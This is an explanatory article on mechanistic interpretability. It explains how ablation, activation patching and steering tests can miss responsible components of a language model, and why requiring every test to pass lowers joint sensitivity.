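# Missing the components that matter when every causal test must be passed

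## What does it mean to require that a component pass every causal test?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by finding the internal parts that produce it. Its main experimental method is intervention, in which a researcher changes the activity of one part while the network runs and measures whether the behaviour changes. There are several kinds of intervention, and any one of them can mislead, so some researchers accept a part as responsible only if it passes a test of every kind. This standard excludes parts that passed one test by accident, but it also excludes some parts that are responsible for the behaviour, because every test misses some of them.

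A *component* is any part of a network that a researcher can intervene on separately, such as a neuron, a direction in activation space (a fixed pattern of activity across many neurons), an attention head (a unit that carries information from earlier words in a text to later ones), or a set of these. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term about as broadly. A component is *responsible* for a behaviour if it takes part in producing it, regardless of test results.

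### A task and a score

The sentence "When Mary and John got to the park, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads, completes such sentences. It attributes most of this behavior to 26 heads, including *name mover heads*, which attend to a name earlier in the sentence and copy it to the output, and *inhibition heads*, which make the name movers attend less to the name that occurs twice.

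They measured the behaviour by the *logit difference*, which in this example is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit is the raw score that the model gives a candidate next word before it converts scores into probabilities. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small averaged a difference of 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one, and it ranked the right name higher 99.3% of the time. The task is trivial for newer models. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports 99.9% accuracy and a logit difference of 5.26 for EuroLLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

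Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer this score to the alternatives. A component that promotes names in general raises both logits, so the subtraction cancels its effect. The score is also continuous, so it detects a component's small contribution even when the model's top answer stays the same.

### Ablation, patching and steering

*Ablation* replaces a component's output with a value that carries no information about the prompt. Zero is the simplest choice, but it is arbitrary because later layers may depend on the component's average output. Wang and colleagues instead used its average over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names, which preserves the grammar but removes information about which name occurs twice. If the logit difference falls after the replacement, researchers call the component *necessary* for the behaviour.

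*Activation patching* needs two runs of the model, one on the clean prompt above and one on a corrupted prompt, such as the same sentence with "Mary gave a drink to" at the end, which makes "John" the right answer. The researcher copies a component's activity from one run into the other. *Noising* puts corrupted activity into the clean run, to see whether the preference for "Mary" weakens. *Denoising* puts clean activity into the corrupted run, to see whether that preference returns. Heimersheim and Nanda read a noising effect as evidence that the activity is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and a denoising effect as evidence that it is sufficient to restore it. They add that neither result implies the other. Patching can only find components that deal with the difference between the two prompts.

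A common scale for denoising runs from 0 (no recovery) to 1 (full recovery):

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched score} - \text{corrupted score}}{\text{clean score} - \text{corrupted score}}$$

For GPT-2 small, *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports a clean score of 3.55, and a score of −3.55 when corrupted activity replaces the output of every head. If denoising a single head raised the score from −3.55 to −2.13, that head would have recovered 1.42 of the 7.10 logits between the two reported scores, a fraction of 0.20.

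*Steering* means adding to a component's activity or scaling it, by chosen amounts, to see whether the behaviour moves in the predicted direction. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) steered an inhibition head in GPT-2 small by setting its output to points along a single line in activation space. They used 200 prompts, half of which named the indirect object first. Setting the output towards one end of the line made a name mover head avoid the first name in the sentence, and setting it towards the other end made it avoid the second, regardless of which name was correct. Doing the same to random heads had no such effect. A result like this is evidence of *control*, which means that someone can set what depends on the component by setting the component itself.

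### Necessity, sufficiency and control as test results

In logic, A is necessary for B if B never occurs without A. Ablating a head on a sample of prompts cannot establish this, and researchers who call a head necessary seldom mean it. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, defines necessity experimentally, calling a component necessary when removing it reliably damages the measured behaviour. The logical definition would also wrongly classify the name movers as unnecessary. When Wang and colleagues removed all of them at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying, an effect called *self-repair*.

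Biologists have had the same argument. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, Motojiro Yoshihara and Motoyuki Yoshihara proposed replacing "necessary and sufficient" with "indispensable and inducing", as a closer match to what perturbation experiments can show. Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, replied that geneticists had only ever used the phrase as shorthand for the results of different kinds of experiment. The shorthand is harmless as long as everyone knows which experiment it stands for, but in interpretability they may not. Barez and colleagues measure sufficiency by fixing everything outside the component at reference values and recording how much of the behaviour remains. Denoising, by contrast, restores the component and lets all later layers respond to it. An inhibition head, which affects the answer mainly through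 later heads, could therefore do well in denoising but score near zero on Barez and colleagues' measure.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability claims should be stated in the language of causal inference. They say that an ablation or a patch supports a claim about how that edit changes a chosen metric over a chosen set of prompts, but does not by itself show that the component is *the* mechanism.

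### From a measured effect to a verdict

Each of these experiments produces a number, so deciding whether a component passes requires a *threshold*, usually written τ, which is the smallest effect that counts as a pass. Suppose a researcher sets it at 10% of the clean score of 3.56 logits, or about 0.36 logits. A head passes if ablating it lowers the score to 3.10, but fails if ablating it lowers the score only to 3.30, even though its contribution may be real. Barez and colleagues, who use such a threshold in their evaluation framework, concede that thresholds may lack theoretical grounding.

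The choice of score matters as much as the choice of threshold. When Merullo and colleagues swapped the inhibition signal between pairs of nearly identical prompts, the logit difference fell by 97.5%, but the model switched to the other name in only 35% of cases. The signal would pass a 50% threshold on the first measure but fail it on the second.

Set against the truth, a verdict can come out in four ways:

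| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Responsible** | correct acceptance | *miss* (false negative) |
| **Not responsible** | *false pass* (false positive) | correct rejection |

Statisticians use the same table when they test many hypotheses at once, as in *Most Powerful Test with Exact Family-Wise Error Rate Control* (2025), but with "accept" and "reject" swapped. Their hypothesis is normally that there is no effect, so rejecting it means accepting the component.

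Misses happen partly because researchers estimate effects from a finite sample of prompts. The *power* of a test is the chance that one given component, with its given true effect, passes on a fresh sample. *Sensitivity* is the share of all responsible components that the test passes, which on average over samples is the mean of their powers. With m responsible components whose powers are p₁ to pₘ,

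$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i$$

The literature on multiple testing calls this quantity average power. *Average Power and λ-power in Multiple Testing Scenarios* (2018) defines it as the expected proportion of true effects that a procedure declares significant.

A test's sensitivity can differ widely from its power to detect a particular component. Suppose four heads are responsible for a behaviour, and ablating them lowers the score by 20%, 14%, 10% and 6% respectively. The threshold for passing is 10%. With the number of prompts available, the estimates are normally distributed around the true value, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The test has a power of 0.99 for the head with the 20% effect, since that head fails only if its estimate is at least two and a half standard deviations too low. For the others, the power is 0.84, 0.50 and 0.16. The test's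 sensitivity is the average of the four, 0.62, though none of the heads has that chance of passing. The sensitivity would be the same if the power were 0.62 for every head and the misses were spread evenly, but here they fall mostly on the two weakest heads.

### The all-must-pass rule

Now let a researcher run k tests on component c. Write $\hat{s}_j(c)$ for the measured effect in test j, counted as positive when it goes in the predicted direction, and $\tau_j$ for that test's threshold. The *all-must-pass rule* is

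$$\text{accept } c \text{ only if } \hat{s}_1(c) \ge \tau_1 \text{ and } \hat{s}_2(c) \ge \tau_2 \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } \hat{s}_k(c) \ge \tau_k$$

A component that clears every threshold but one gets the same verdict as a component that clears none.

The reason to require every test is that a component can pass any one of them for the wrong reason. For example, a head that produces nearly the same output on every prompt carries no information about Mary or John, but if later layers rely on that constant output, ablating the head by setting its output to zero disrupts them and lowers the score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, raises the more general concern that ablation and steering can both create activity unlike anything the network produces in normal use.

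Denoising has a different weakness, which Heimersheim and Nanda point out. The corrupted run strongly favours the wrong name, so a patch that only damages the model, so that it favours neither name, raises the logit difference. On the scale above, a change from −3.55 to 0 counts as a recovery of 0.5, although the model has regained no ability to pick the right name.

Patching a single direction can go wrong more subtly. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe two directions in a component's activity. The first differs between the clean and corrupted prompts but has no effect on later layers. The second would change the answer if it were active, but it has the same value on both prompts. Patching either alone leaves the answer unchanged. Patching along a mixture of the two uses the difference in the first direction to activate the second, which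 changes the answer even though the network never computed its answer that way. Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 small, on the indirect-object task itself.

Successfully steering a model by editing a component shows that the component can change the behaviour, but not that the network uses it for that purpose. The clearest warning comes from Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*. They studied a model with 1,024 attention heads, 16 of which earlier methods had identified as the location of truthfulness. Simple edits to those 16 heads made the model's answers more truthful, while the same kind of edit to random heads did much less. But when they searched for the best possible edit at each location, random sets of heads often did as well as the chosen 16. Of 24 single heads drawn at random, five were each enough to match fine-tuning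 the whole model.

The best argument for combining the tests is that these errors have different causes. The misleading direction that Makelov and colleagues found lies in a layer that contributes almost nothing to the task, so ablating the layer would have exposed the error. Quirke describes a case that needed a further check. In a model of the Qwen family, ablating a small set of heads damaged the model's arithmetic with clock times, and restoring the clean activity of the leading head repaired 82% of the damage. These results suggested that the head carries the instruction to add, but a further test showed that it was passing on general context. Copying its activity from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21, but the rise was 1.34 in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation. Quirke therefore asks for several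 kinds of evidence together before concluding that a component has such a role, and Barez and colleagues hold that no single dimension of evaluation is enough.

The argument is sound for false passes, because each added test can only remove components from the accepted set. But an added test can also remove responsible components. One that passes ablation and denoising may still fail steering, and the rule then discards it. The share of responsible components that pass all k tests is the rule's *joint sensitivity*, and the rule's value to anyone who wants a complete account of a behaviour depends on it.

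## Why can a component that matters fail a single test?

A test compares a component's effect, averaged over prompts, with a threshold. In a *sampling miss*, the component's true average effect is above the threshold, but the estimate from a limited set of prompts falls below it. Testing on more prompts would correct the error. In a *structural miss*, the component helps produce the behaviour, but its true average effect is below the threshold, so testing on more prompts only makes it more likely to fail.

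### Too few prompts

Let μ be the true average effect, σ the standard deviation of the effect from one prompt to the next, n the number of prompts and τ the threshold. The average over n prompts varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of σ/√n, and its distribution is close to normal once n reaches a few dozen. The chance that it clears the threshold is therefore

$$\text{power} = \Phi\left(\frac{(\mu - \tau)\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}\right)$$

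where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations. Take the threshold of 0.36 logits from the indirect-object example, and two heads that both contribute to the right answer. Ablating one costs 0.40 logits on average and ablating the other costs 0.32, with standard deviations of half those amounts.

| Prompts | Power, true effect 0.40 | Power, true effect 0.32 |
|---|---|---|
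| 25 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.006 |
| 400 | above 0.999 | below 0.001 |

With 25 prompts, the stronger head fails about one time in six because of sampling error. The weaker head fails because its true mean effect is below the threshold, and the few passes it gets at 25 prompts are due to chance and disappear as the number of prompts grows. The stronger head needs (1.645σ/(μ − τ))² prompts, or 68, to pass with probability 0.95. If its margin over the threshold were half as large, it would need four times as many.

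The spread in this example is realistic. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed the exact effect of intervening on each connection between components in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation was often close to half the mean. Researchers usually replace this slow computation with a fast gradient-based approximation, and its standard deviation often exceeded its mean. Doubling σ quadruples the number of prompts needed.

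Méloux and colleagues then checked how much this noise changes a finished *circuit*, the set of components and connections that a method selects to explain a behaviour. For three models and three tasks, they drew 100 new datasets by resampling their prompts with replacement, so that each dataset repeated some prompts and left out others, and reran the whole selection each time. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. It averaged 0.561, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. The index was 0.790 for freshly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts, so all three values fell below the 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose as a minimum for calling a circuit stable under resampling.

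These figures are not miss rates, because nobody knows which connections are truly responsible, and connections close to the cutoff could account for much of the turnover. Some of the instability also comes from the choice of settings rather than from sampling. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, changing both the replacement value and how scores were combined across prompts produced a circuit whose Jaccard index with the original was 0.086. Collecting more data would not establish which of the two configurations is right.

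Test results seem to be steadier for whole attention heads than for single connections. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ablated each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads on a word-copying task and ranked them by effect. The rankings from two different sets of 100 prompts had a correlation of 0.974. The task was artificial and very regular, which probably made the rankings more consistent.

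A researcher may also want to be confident that the true value, and not just the measured average, is above the threshold. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, asked how many interventions this takes at 95% confidence, using a method that remains valid if the researcher keeps checking the result and stops early. The tests used sets of 3 to 13 heads from the indirect-object circuit, which recovered between 0.959 and 0.972 of the clean behaviour when patched. Again, more interventions were needed when the recovery was closer to the threshold. Certifying a recovery of at least 0.90 took 102 to 118 interventions, while certifying 0.95 took 357 for the set that recovered 0.972 and 1,545 for the set that recovered 0.959.

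A simpler method, which uses only the scores' range of 0 to 1 and ignores how little they vary, needed at least 1,875 interventions for the 0.90 claim. When the number of interventions n is fixed in advance, this method requires n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²), where ε is the allowed error and δ is the chance of exceeding it. An error of 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 interventions. Keeping that confidence for all 144 heads at once means dividing δ by 144, which raises the number to 1,732 per head.

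These numbers are practical on small models, so a careful researcher can make sampling misses rare, except for components whose effects lie very near the threshold. Asiaee adds that a certificate covers only the chosen score and kind of intervention. If that intervention understates what a component does, the certified score will be precise but too low.

### Self-repair

When ablation understates a component's importance, the cause is usually self-repair, which Wang and colleagues saw when they removed the name movers. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied self-repair in the same circuit in *Conditional Co-Ablation*.

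1. In the intact model, three name mover heads write "Mary" to the output. Eight *backup name movers* are able to do the same but contribute little. A few *negative name movers* push against the name.
2. The researcher ablates the three name movers, and their contribution disappears.
3. The backup heads now write "Mary" more strongly, and the negative heads push against it less.
4. The final score therefore falls by much less than the name movers had been contributing.

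When Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers, the heads that write the answer, the score on their prompts fell from 2.57 to 2.29, or by 11%. A test with a 15% threshold would reject these heads. When they ablated the backup heads as well, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the damage from ablating each head alone. They also removed the name movers while holding selected backup heads at their original outputs. The score then dropped sharply, which confirms that the change in those backup heads had kept the score from falling further.

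Self-repair can cause two misses at once. The name movers fail the test because other heads compensate when they are ablated, and the backups fail because they contribute little or nothing until then. Gong and colleagues construct a case in which a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant component have the same activity, the same gradient and the same effect when ablated alone, which proves that no score computed from those three quantities in the intact model can tell them apart. Whether rejecting such a backup counts as a miss depends partly on the definition. It is fair to reject a head that contributes nothing to the behaviour in ordinary runs, but doing so leaves out a part of the network that would preserve the behaviour if other components were ablated. Rejecting a backup that already contributes a little is clearly a miss.

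Their remedy, *conditional co-ablation*, measures each candidate's ablation effect twice, once with the name movers in place and once with them removed, and ranks candidates by the increase. This method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary single ablation and 50% for guessing. The improvement disappeared when they removed three other heads instead of the name movers, even though removing those heads did similar damage. However, to use this method, the researcher must already know the main heads, which are the ones self-repair hides.

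The effect is not peculiar to one circuit. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues ablated entire layers of a language model, found later layers compensating, and named this the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grew new heads. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then ablated single heads in several families of models on ordinary text. They compared the change in the right word's logit with the change in the head's *direct effect*, which is what the head itself adds to that logit without passing through later components:

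$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 logits but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. With a threshold of 0.36, this head would pass a direct-effect test but fail an ablation test.

When a head in a later layer was removed, the model often partly made up for the loss, but the amount varied widely from word to word, and sometimes the model did better without the head. This variation adds to σ, so self-repair makes sampling misses more common as well as structural ones. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of the effect to normalisation, a step that divides the network's running total of activity by its size. Removing a head usually shrinks the total, so the division amplifies what is left, even if no other component responds. They conclude that self-repair probably has no single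 explanation.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one, and that the compensation was there before anyone ablated anything. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and located one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the verdict. Instead of deleting that signal, they turned it down gradually. A dose of λ = 1 leaves the signal as it was, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it. At each dose they measured how much another part of the network, r, contributed to the right verdict. The results followed a straight line:

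$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Most of the parts had a negative slope γ, which makes them *counterweights*. Suppose own is −0.2 and γ is −0.3. The part then contributes −0.5 to the right verdict in the intact model, but only −0.2 when the signal is removed. An ablation study would record a gain of 0.3 and describe the part as compensating for the lost signal, although it followed the same rule in both cases.

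Of 81 parts that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at intermediate doses well. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads within reach of the intervention fitted a line, and all seven were counterweights. The other three remain unexplained. Ahmad and colleagues claim this linear law only for doses between 1 and −1. They also found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate, though the two groups studied different parts and tasks.

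The verdict on a name mover is the same under either account, because its ablation effect is smaller than its contribution and more prompts will not change that. The accounts differ on whether a researcher can find the compensating parts in advance. Dormant parts can be seen only by breaking the circuit, whereas counterweights are already active. Ahmad and colleagues could partly predict the size of the counterweights' slopes from the network's weights alone.

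A related problem arises when one function is divided among several components from the start. *Sparse autoencoders* are auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activity as a combination of a few learned directions, called latents. Many latents correspond to recognisable concepts, but one concept is often split over several of them. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) report in *Many Are My Names* that ablating a single latent rarely changed the behaviour they knew it was tied to. They call these results false negatives and suggest that they occur because other latents carry the same information and the model can recover it from other words in the text. This was a preliminary check, and they give no count.

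### Replacement values, saturated scores and misplaced hooks

The result of an ablation also depends on the value that replaces the component's output. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, each replacement value is a dose, and the usual choices set that dose by accident. Suppose a neuron's activity is 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false counterpart. Setting it to 4 removes the distinction. On the true statement, setting it to 0 is a dose of −4, which pushes the activity far past the value that stands for "false". On the false statement, setting it to 0 is a dose of +4, which strengthens the correct signal. A researcher who tested only false statements could therefore find that ablating the neuron improves the model's answers, and reject the neuron.

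Rushing and Nanda observed something similar in a small model. Zeroing a head in the last attention layer sometimes raised the logit of the correct word, even when the head's direct effect was to raise it, because normalisation amplified everything else. Replacing the head's output with its average, or with its output on an unrelated text, disturbed the normalisation less often.

A component can also fail a test because the score doesn't register its effect. GPT-2 small got 0% of Huang's arithmetic questions right, so accuracy could not fall further whatever Huang removed. On the copying task it got 99.5% right, and accuracy there falls only if an ablation changes the model's first choice. Ablating one of the five most important heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average. For a typical prompt, that reduces the word's probability from about 0.44 to 0.29, and the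 word may well still be the model's first choice. Collecting more prompts helps a little on the copying task, where a few answers will be close calls, but not at all on the arithmetic. Scoring by log-probability solves the problem on both tasks.

Finally, the code may ablate the wrong thing. Researchers edit a network's activity with *hooks*, short functions that run at a chosen point in the computation. An attention layer in GPT-2 computes the outputs of its 12 heads, then multiplies them by a matrix that blends them. A hook placed after the blending can still overwrite one-twelfth of the numbers, but those numbers contain contributions from every head. Huang found this mistake in existing code and compared its results with those of the correct version. The head effects were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.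 Such an error can make a responsible head look useless no matter how many prompts are tested, and nothing in the output reveals the mistake.

### Patching between prompts that are too similar

If a component has the same activity on both prompts, patching that activity from one run into the other changes nothing, so the measured effect is zero however important the component is.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example. The researchers trained small models on Python code with most of the weights fixed at zero, which makes the remaining connections easier to trace. One task was to predict whether ".add" or "+=" should follow a variable name, which depends on whether an earlier line defined the variable as a set or a string. The model first uses one attention head to copy the variable's name, such as "current", to the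 place where the program defines its value. A later head then uses the name to find that place and retrieve the value's type.

Each pair of test prompts differed in the type but used the same variable name. The parts that copy the name were therefore equally active on both, so patching did not detect them, although the second step cannot work without them. Replacing their activity with its average over many programs would remove the name and reveal their role. Gao and colleagues found that patching made good scores much easier to get but led to circuits they considered unsatisfying, and they relied on replacing activity with its average instead.

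The same thing happens with the indirect-object pair from the previous section. Its two sentences are identical up to the comma after "park", and GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its activity on those words is identical too. Patching a component there has no effect, even if the component records which names occur and where. More pairs built the same way would also show no effect, but pairs in which the names themselves change would help.

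### Steering by the wrong amount or in the wrong direction

Most steering experiments take a fixed direction v, multiply it by a strength α, and add it to the network's activity h, so that h becomes h + αv. Nothing visible happens if α is too small, and the behaviour can disappear again if α is too large.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain why, using a simplified language model. In that model, steering changes each word's logit in a straight line, with its own slope M. Probabilities must add up to one, so a word z gains only while its slope is above the average slope of all words, weighted by their current probabilities:

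$$\frac{d \log p_z}{d\alpha} = M_z - \sum_{w} p_w M_w$$

As α grows, words with steep slopes become more probable and pull the average slope up. The probability of any word except the steepest and the least steep therefore rises and then falls. Suppose "Mary" starts with a logit of 2 and has a slope of 2, a second word starts at 0 with a slope of 3, and a third starts at 4 with a slope of 0.

| Strength α | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
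|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Mary" | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

A researcher who tried only α = 4 would see no effect. The difference between the logits of "Mary" and the third word would have grown from −2 to 6 over the same range, so the choice of score also matters here. Experiments on eleven real models supported the predictions. The position of the peak also depends on the text, so using one strength for all prompts will be too weak for some and too strong for others.

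Strong steering damages current models in other ways. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that stronger uniform steering of Qwen3.6-27B raised the cross-entropy of its output, a measure of how improbable a text is. As cross-entropy rose, a judge found the answers less coherent.

Trying a range of strengths prevents many of these misses, but not all. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes attempts to steer five traits of a model that acts as an agent. Autonomy and deference increased with steering strength (α) until they suddenly collapsed. Eagerness to use tools got worse at medium strengths and settled into a different pattern at high ones. For persistence and risk calibration, stronger steering only suppressed the model's usual behavior, and no strength produced the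 intended alternative. The experimenters had found both traits in the network's activity, and a linear readout tracked risk calibration better than deference, which they could steer. The suitable strength also differed between directions, since autonomy tolerated α = 3 and deference collapsed there.

Steering can also fail when the network stores a variable in more than one direction. Suppose two directions carry copies of the same variable and later layers add them. Moving one copy by its normal amount then produces half the normal change, which fails a 60% threshold. Moving that copy twice as far could make up the difference if later layers still respond in proportion. Danilov and colleagues preferred steering to ablation for this reason, and set the strength at twice each latent's highest observed activity. They accept that this takes the network outside its normal range, and they interpret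 only the direction and consistency of the change. The choice of layer also matters. In their 34-layer model, steering at layer 29 had little effect on the text, with only a few layers left to act on the change.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) reports more direct signs that a single direction is often a poor fit. For 36 behaviours of a Llama 2 model, Braun computed the difference in activity between answers that showed the behaviour and answers that did not. Steering worked more reliably when these differences pointed the same way across examples. Different styles of training prompt gave noticeably different directions for the same behaviour that worked about equally well. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a straight line does not approximate how the network represents the behaviour.

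A direction that works on average can fail on many individual prompts. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that every style of training prompt produced directions that raised the average score, yet 29% to 43% of samples moved the wrong way. If the shifts follow a bell curve, those shares imply a standard deviation of about 1.8 to 5.7 times the mean. A test with its threshold at half the true effect would then need roughly 35 to 350 prompts to reach a power of 0.95, compared with three for an effect whose standard deviation is half its mean. More prompts can solve that problem, but they cannot help with the six behaviours that were hardest to steer, where about half of the samples moved the wrong way and the average shift was negative for some prompt styles.

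### Which misses more data can cure

| Cause of the miss | Test affected | Does more data help? |
|---|---|---|
| Few prompts, or an effect that varies widely | All | Yes, if the true effect clears the threshold |
| Self-repair | Ablation | No; ablate the compensating parts as well |
| One function shared by several components | Ablation, and steering at normal strength | No; test the components as a set |
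| Unsuitable replacement value | Ablation | No; compare several values |
| Score at its floor or ceiling | All | Slightly near a ceiling, not at a floor; use log-probability or the logit difference |
| Hook in the wrong place | All | No; correct the code |
| Same activity on both prompts | Patching | Only if the new pairs differ in other respects |
| Push too weak or too strong | Steering | No; try a range of strengths |
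| No single direction fits the variable | Steering | No; steer several directions together |
| Some prompts move the wrong way | Steering | Yes, if the average shift clears the threshold |

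## How likely is a responsible component to pass every test?

Suppose a behaviour depends on 20 components, and a researcher tests each of them by ablation, patching and steering. Fourteen pass ablation. Of those 14, 13 also pass patching, and of those 13, eight also pass steering. Eight of the 20 have then passed everything, so the joint sensitivity is

$$\frac{14}{20}\times\frac{13}{14}\times\frac{8}{13}=\frac{8}{20}=0.40$$

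The intermediate counts cancel, whatever they are. This is the *chain rule* of probability, and for k tests it reads

$$\text{joint sensitivity} = s_1 \times s_{2|1} \times s_{3|1,2} \times \dots \times s_{k|1,\dots,k-1}$$

Here s₁ is the sensitivity of the first test, s₂|₁ is the share of responsible components passing the first test that also pass the second, and so on. The rule holds for any tests in any order, because it only involves counting components.

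The later factors in the chain rule are hard to know. A researcher may have good reason to believe that 90% of all responsible components pass the patching test, but the relevant factor is the pass rate among those that also passed the ablation test, which could be higher or lower.

### When the sensitivities multiply

The later factors reduce to ordinary sensitivities if passes are *independent* among responsible components, meaning that the results of some tests carry no information about the results of the others. The joint sensitivity is then the plain product:

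$$\text{joint sensitivity} = s_1 \times s_2 \times \dots \times s_k$$

The condition applies only to responsible components. Across a whole network, the tests will often agree because most components don't contribute to the behaviour and fail every test. We can't infer from that agreement whether the tests miss the same responsible components.

Suppose, for illustration, that ablation has a sensitivity of 0.7, patching 0.9 and steering 0.6. If passes are independent, the joint sensitivity is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.378. Of 20 responsible components, an average of 14 pass ablation, 12.6 also pass patching, and about 7.6 pass all three. Requiring all three passes therefore misses about 62% of responsible components, although no single test misses more than 40%.

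Improving the weakest test helps most. Raising the sensitivity of steering from 0.6 to 0.7 lifts the product to 0.441. The same 0.1 increase would lift it to 0.432 if applied to ablation, or to 0.420 if applied to patching, whose sensitivity would then be perfect.

Drug researchers face this problem when regulators require a trial to show a benefit on each of several outcomes. A migraine drug, for example, may have to relieve both the headache and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. According to *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a trial with 80% power on each of two independent outcomes has only 64% power to succeed on both, so it would miss an effective drug 36% of the time. *Multiple Co-primary Endpoints* (Offen, Chuang-Stein and colleagues, 2007) puts the power at 51% for three outcomes and 41% for four.

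Those figures describe the power to detect one drug's effects, which corresponds here to the power to detect one component's effects. If the researcher draws fresh prompts for each test, the sampling errors are independent, and the component's chance of passing every test is exactly the product of its powers. A test's sensitivity is an average over many components, so even with fresh prompts, the product of the sensitivities may not equal the average chance of passing every test. For example, some components may have large effects in every test while others have small effects in every test.

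More data can restore the power lost to sampling misses. To give a component an 80% chance of passing three independent tests, each test needs a power of 0.93, since 0.93³ is about 0.80. Raising a test's power from 0.80 to 0.93 takes about three times as many prompts, by the power formula in the previous section. Components with a structural miss in any of the three tests would still fail.

Lower thresholds would let some of those components pass, but drug researchers have argued about the drawbacks of a similar change in clinical trials. Offen and colleagues, a team sponsored by the American pharmaceutical industry's trade association, urged regulators to accept a modestly looser significance level for each outcome when a trial must succeed on all of them. The FDA rejects this because it could undermine the interpretation of each effect that matters for approval. The same objection applies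 in interpretability, where a lower ablation threshold lets more responsible heads pass but makes passing weaker evidence that the behaviour needs the head.

### Limits that hold under any dependence

Even when nobody knows how the tests depend on each other, their separate sensitivities confine the joint sensitivity to a range:

$$\max\left(0,\; \sum_{j=1}^{k} s_j-(k-1)\right) \;\le\; \text{joint sensitivity} \;\le\; \min(s_1,\dots,s_k)$$

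A component that passes every test must pass the steering test. In the example, 12 of the 20 components pass steering, so at most 12 can pass every test. The same argument gives an upper limit for each test, and the test with the lowest sensitivity gives the tightest one.

For the lower limit, count the misses. Ablation misses six components, patching misses two and steering misses eight, which makes 16 misses. A component fails the rule only if at least one test misses it, so at most 16 components fail and at least four pass. In general, the share that fails is at most the sum of the separate miss rates:

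$$1-\text{joint sensitivity} \;\le\; \sum_{j=1}^{k}(1-s_j) \;=\; k-\sum_{j=1}^{k}s_j$$

Rearranging gives the lower limit, and zero replaces it when the result is negative, since a share cannot be.

Both limits can occur. The table shows how the 20 components fare in the three tests under three patterns of misses. Each test has the same sensitivity in all three patterns.

| Pattern of misses | Pass ablation | Also pass patching | Also pass steering | Joint sensitivity |
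|---|---|---|---|---|
| No component fails more than one test | 14 | 12 | 4 | 0.20 |
| Passes are independent (averages) | 14 | 12.6 | 7.6 | 0.378 |
| Every component that fails ablation or patching also fails steering | 14 | 14 | 12 | 0.60 |

The rule could therefore find anything from a fifth to three-fifths of the responsible components, and the three sensitivities alone cannot narrow that range.

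The chance that a responsible component passes every test is at most its chance of passing the least powerful one. If steering has a power of 0.6, the rule would miss 40% of the responsible components even if ablation and patching were perfect. *Power and sample size for clinical trials when efficacy is required* (2005) proves the same limit for drug trials, where the power to succeed on every outcome is no more than the smallest of the separate powers. It also warns that calculating the sample size each outcome needs alone and using the largest often makes the trial too small, especially when the effects are of similar size. If three independent tests each need about 100 prompts to reach a power of 0.8, running each on 100 prompts gives a joint power of 0.51. Using the largest sample size works when one test needs far more prompts than the others, because the others almost never miss a responsible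 component at that size.

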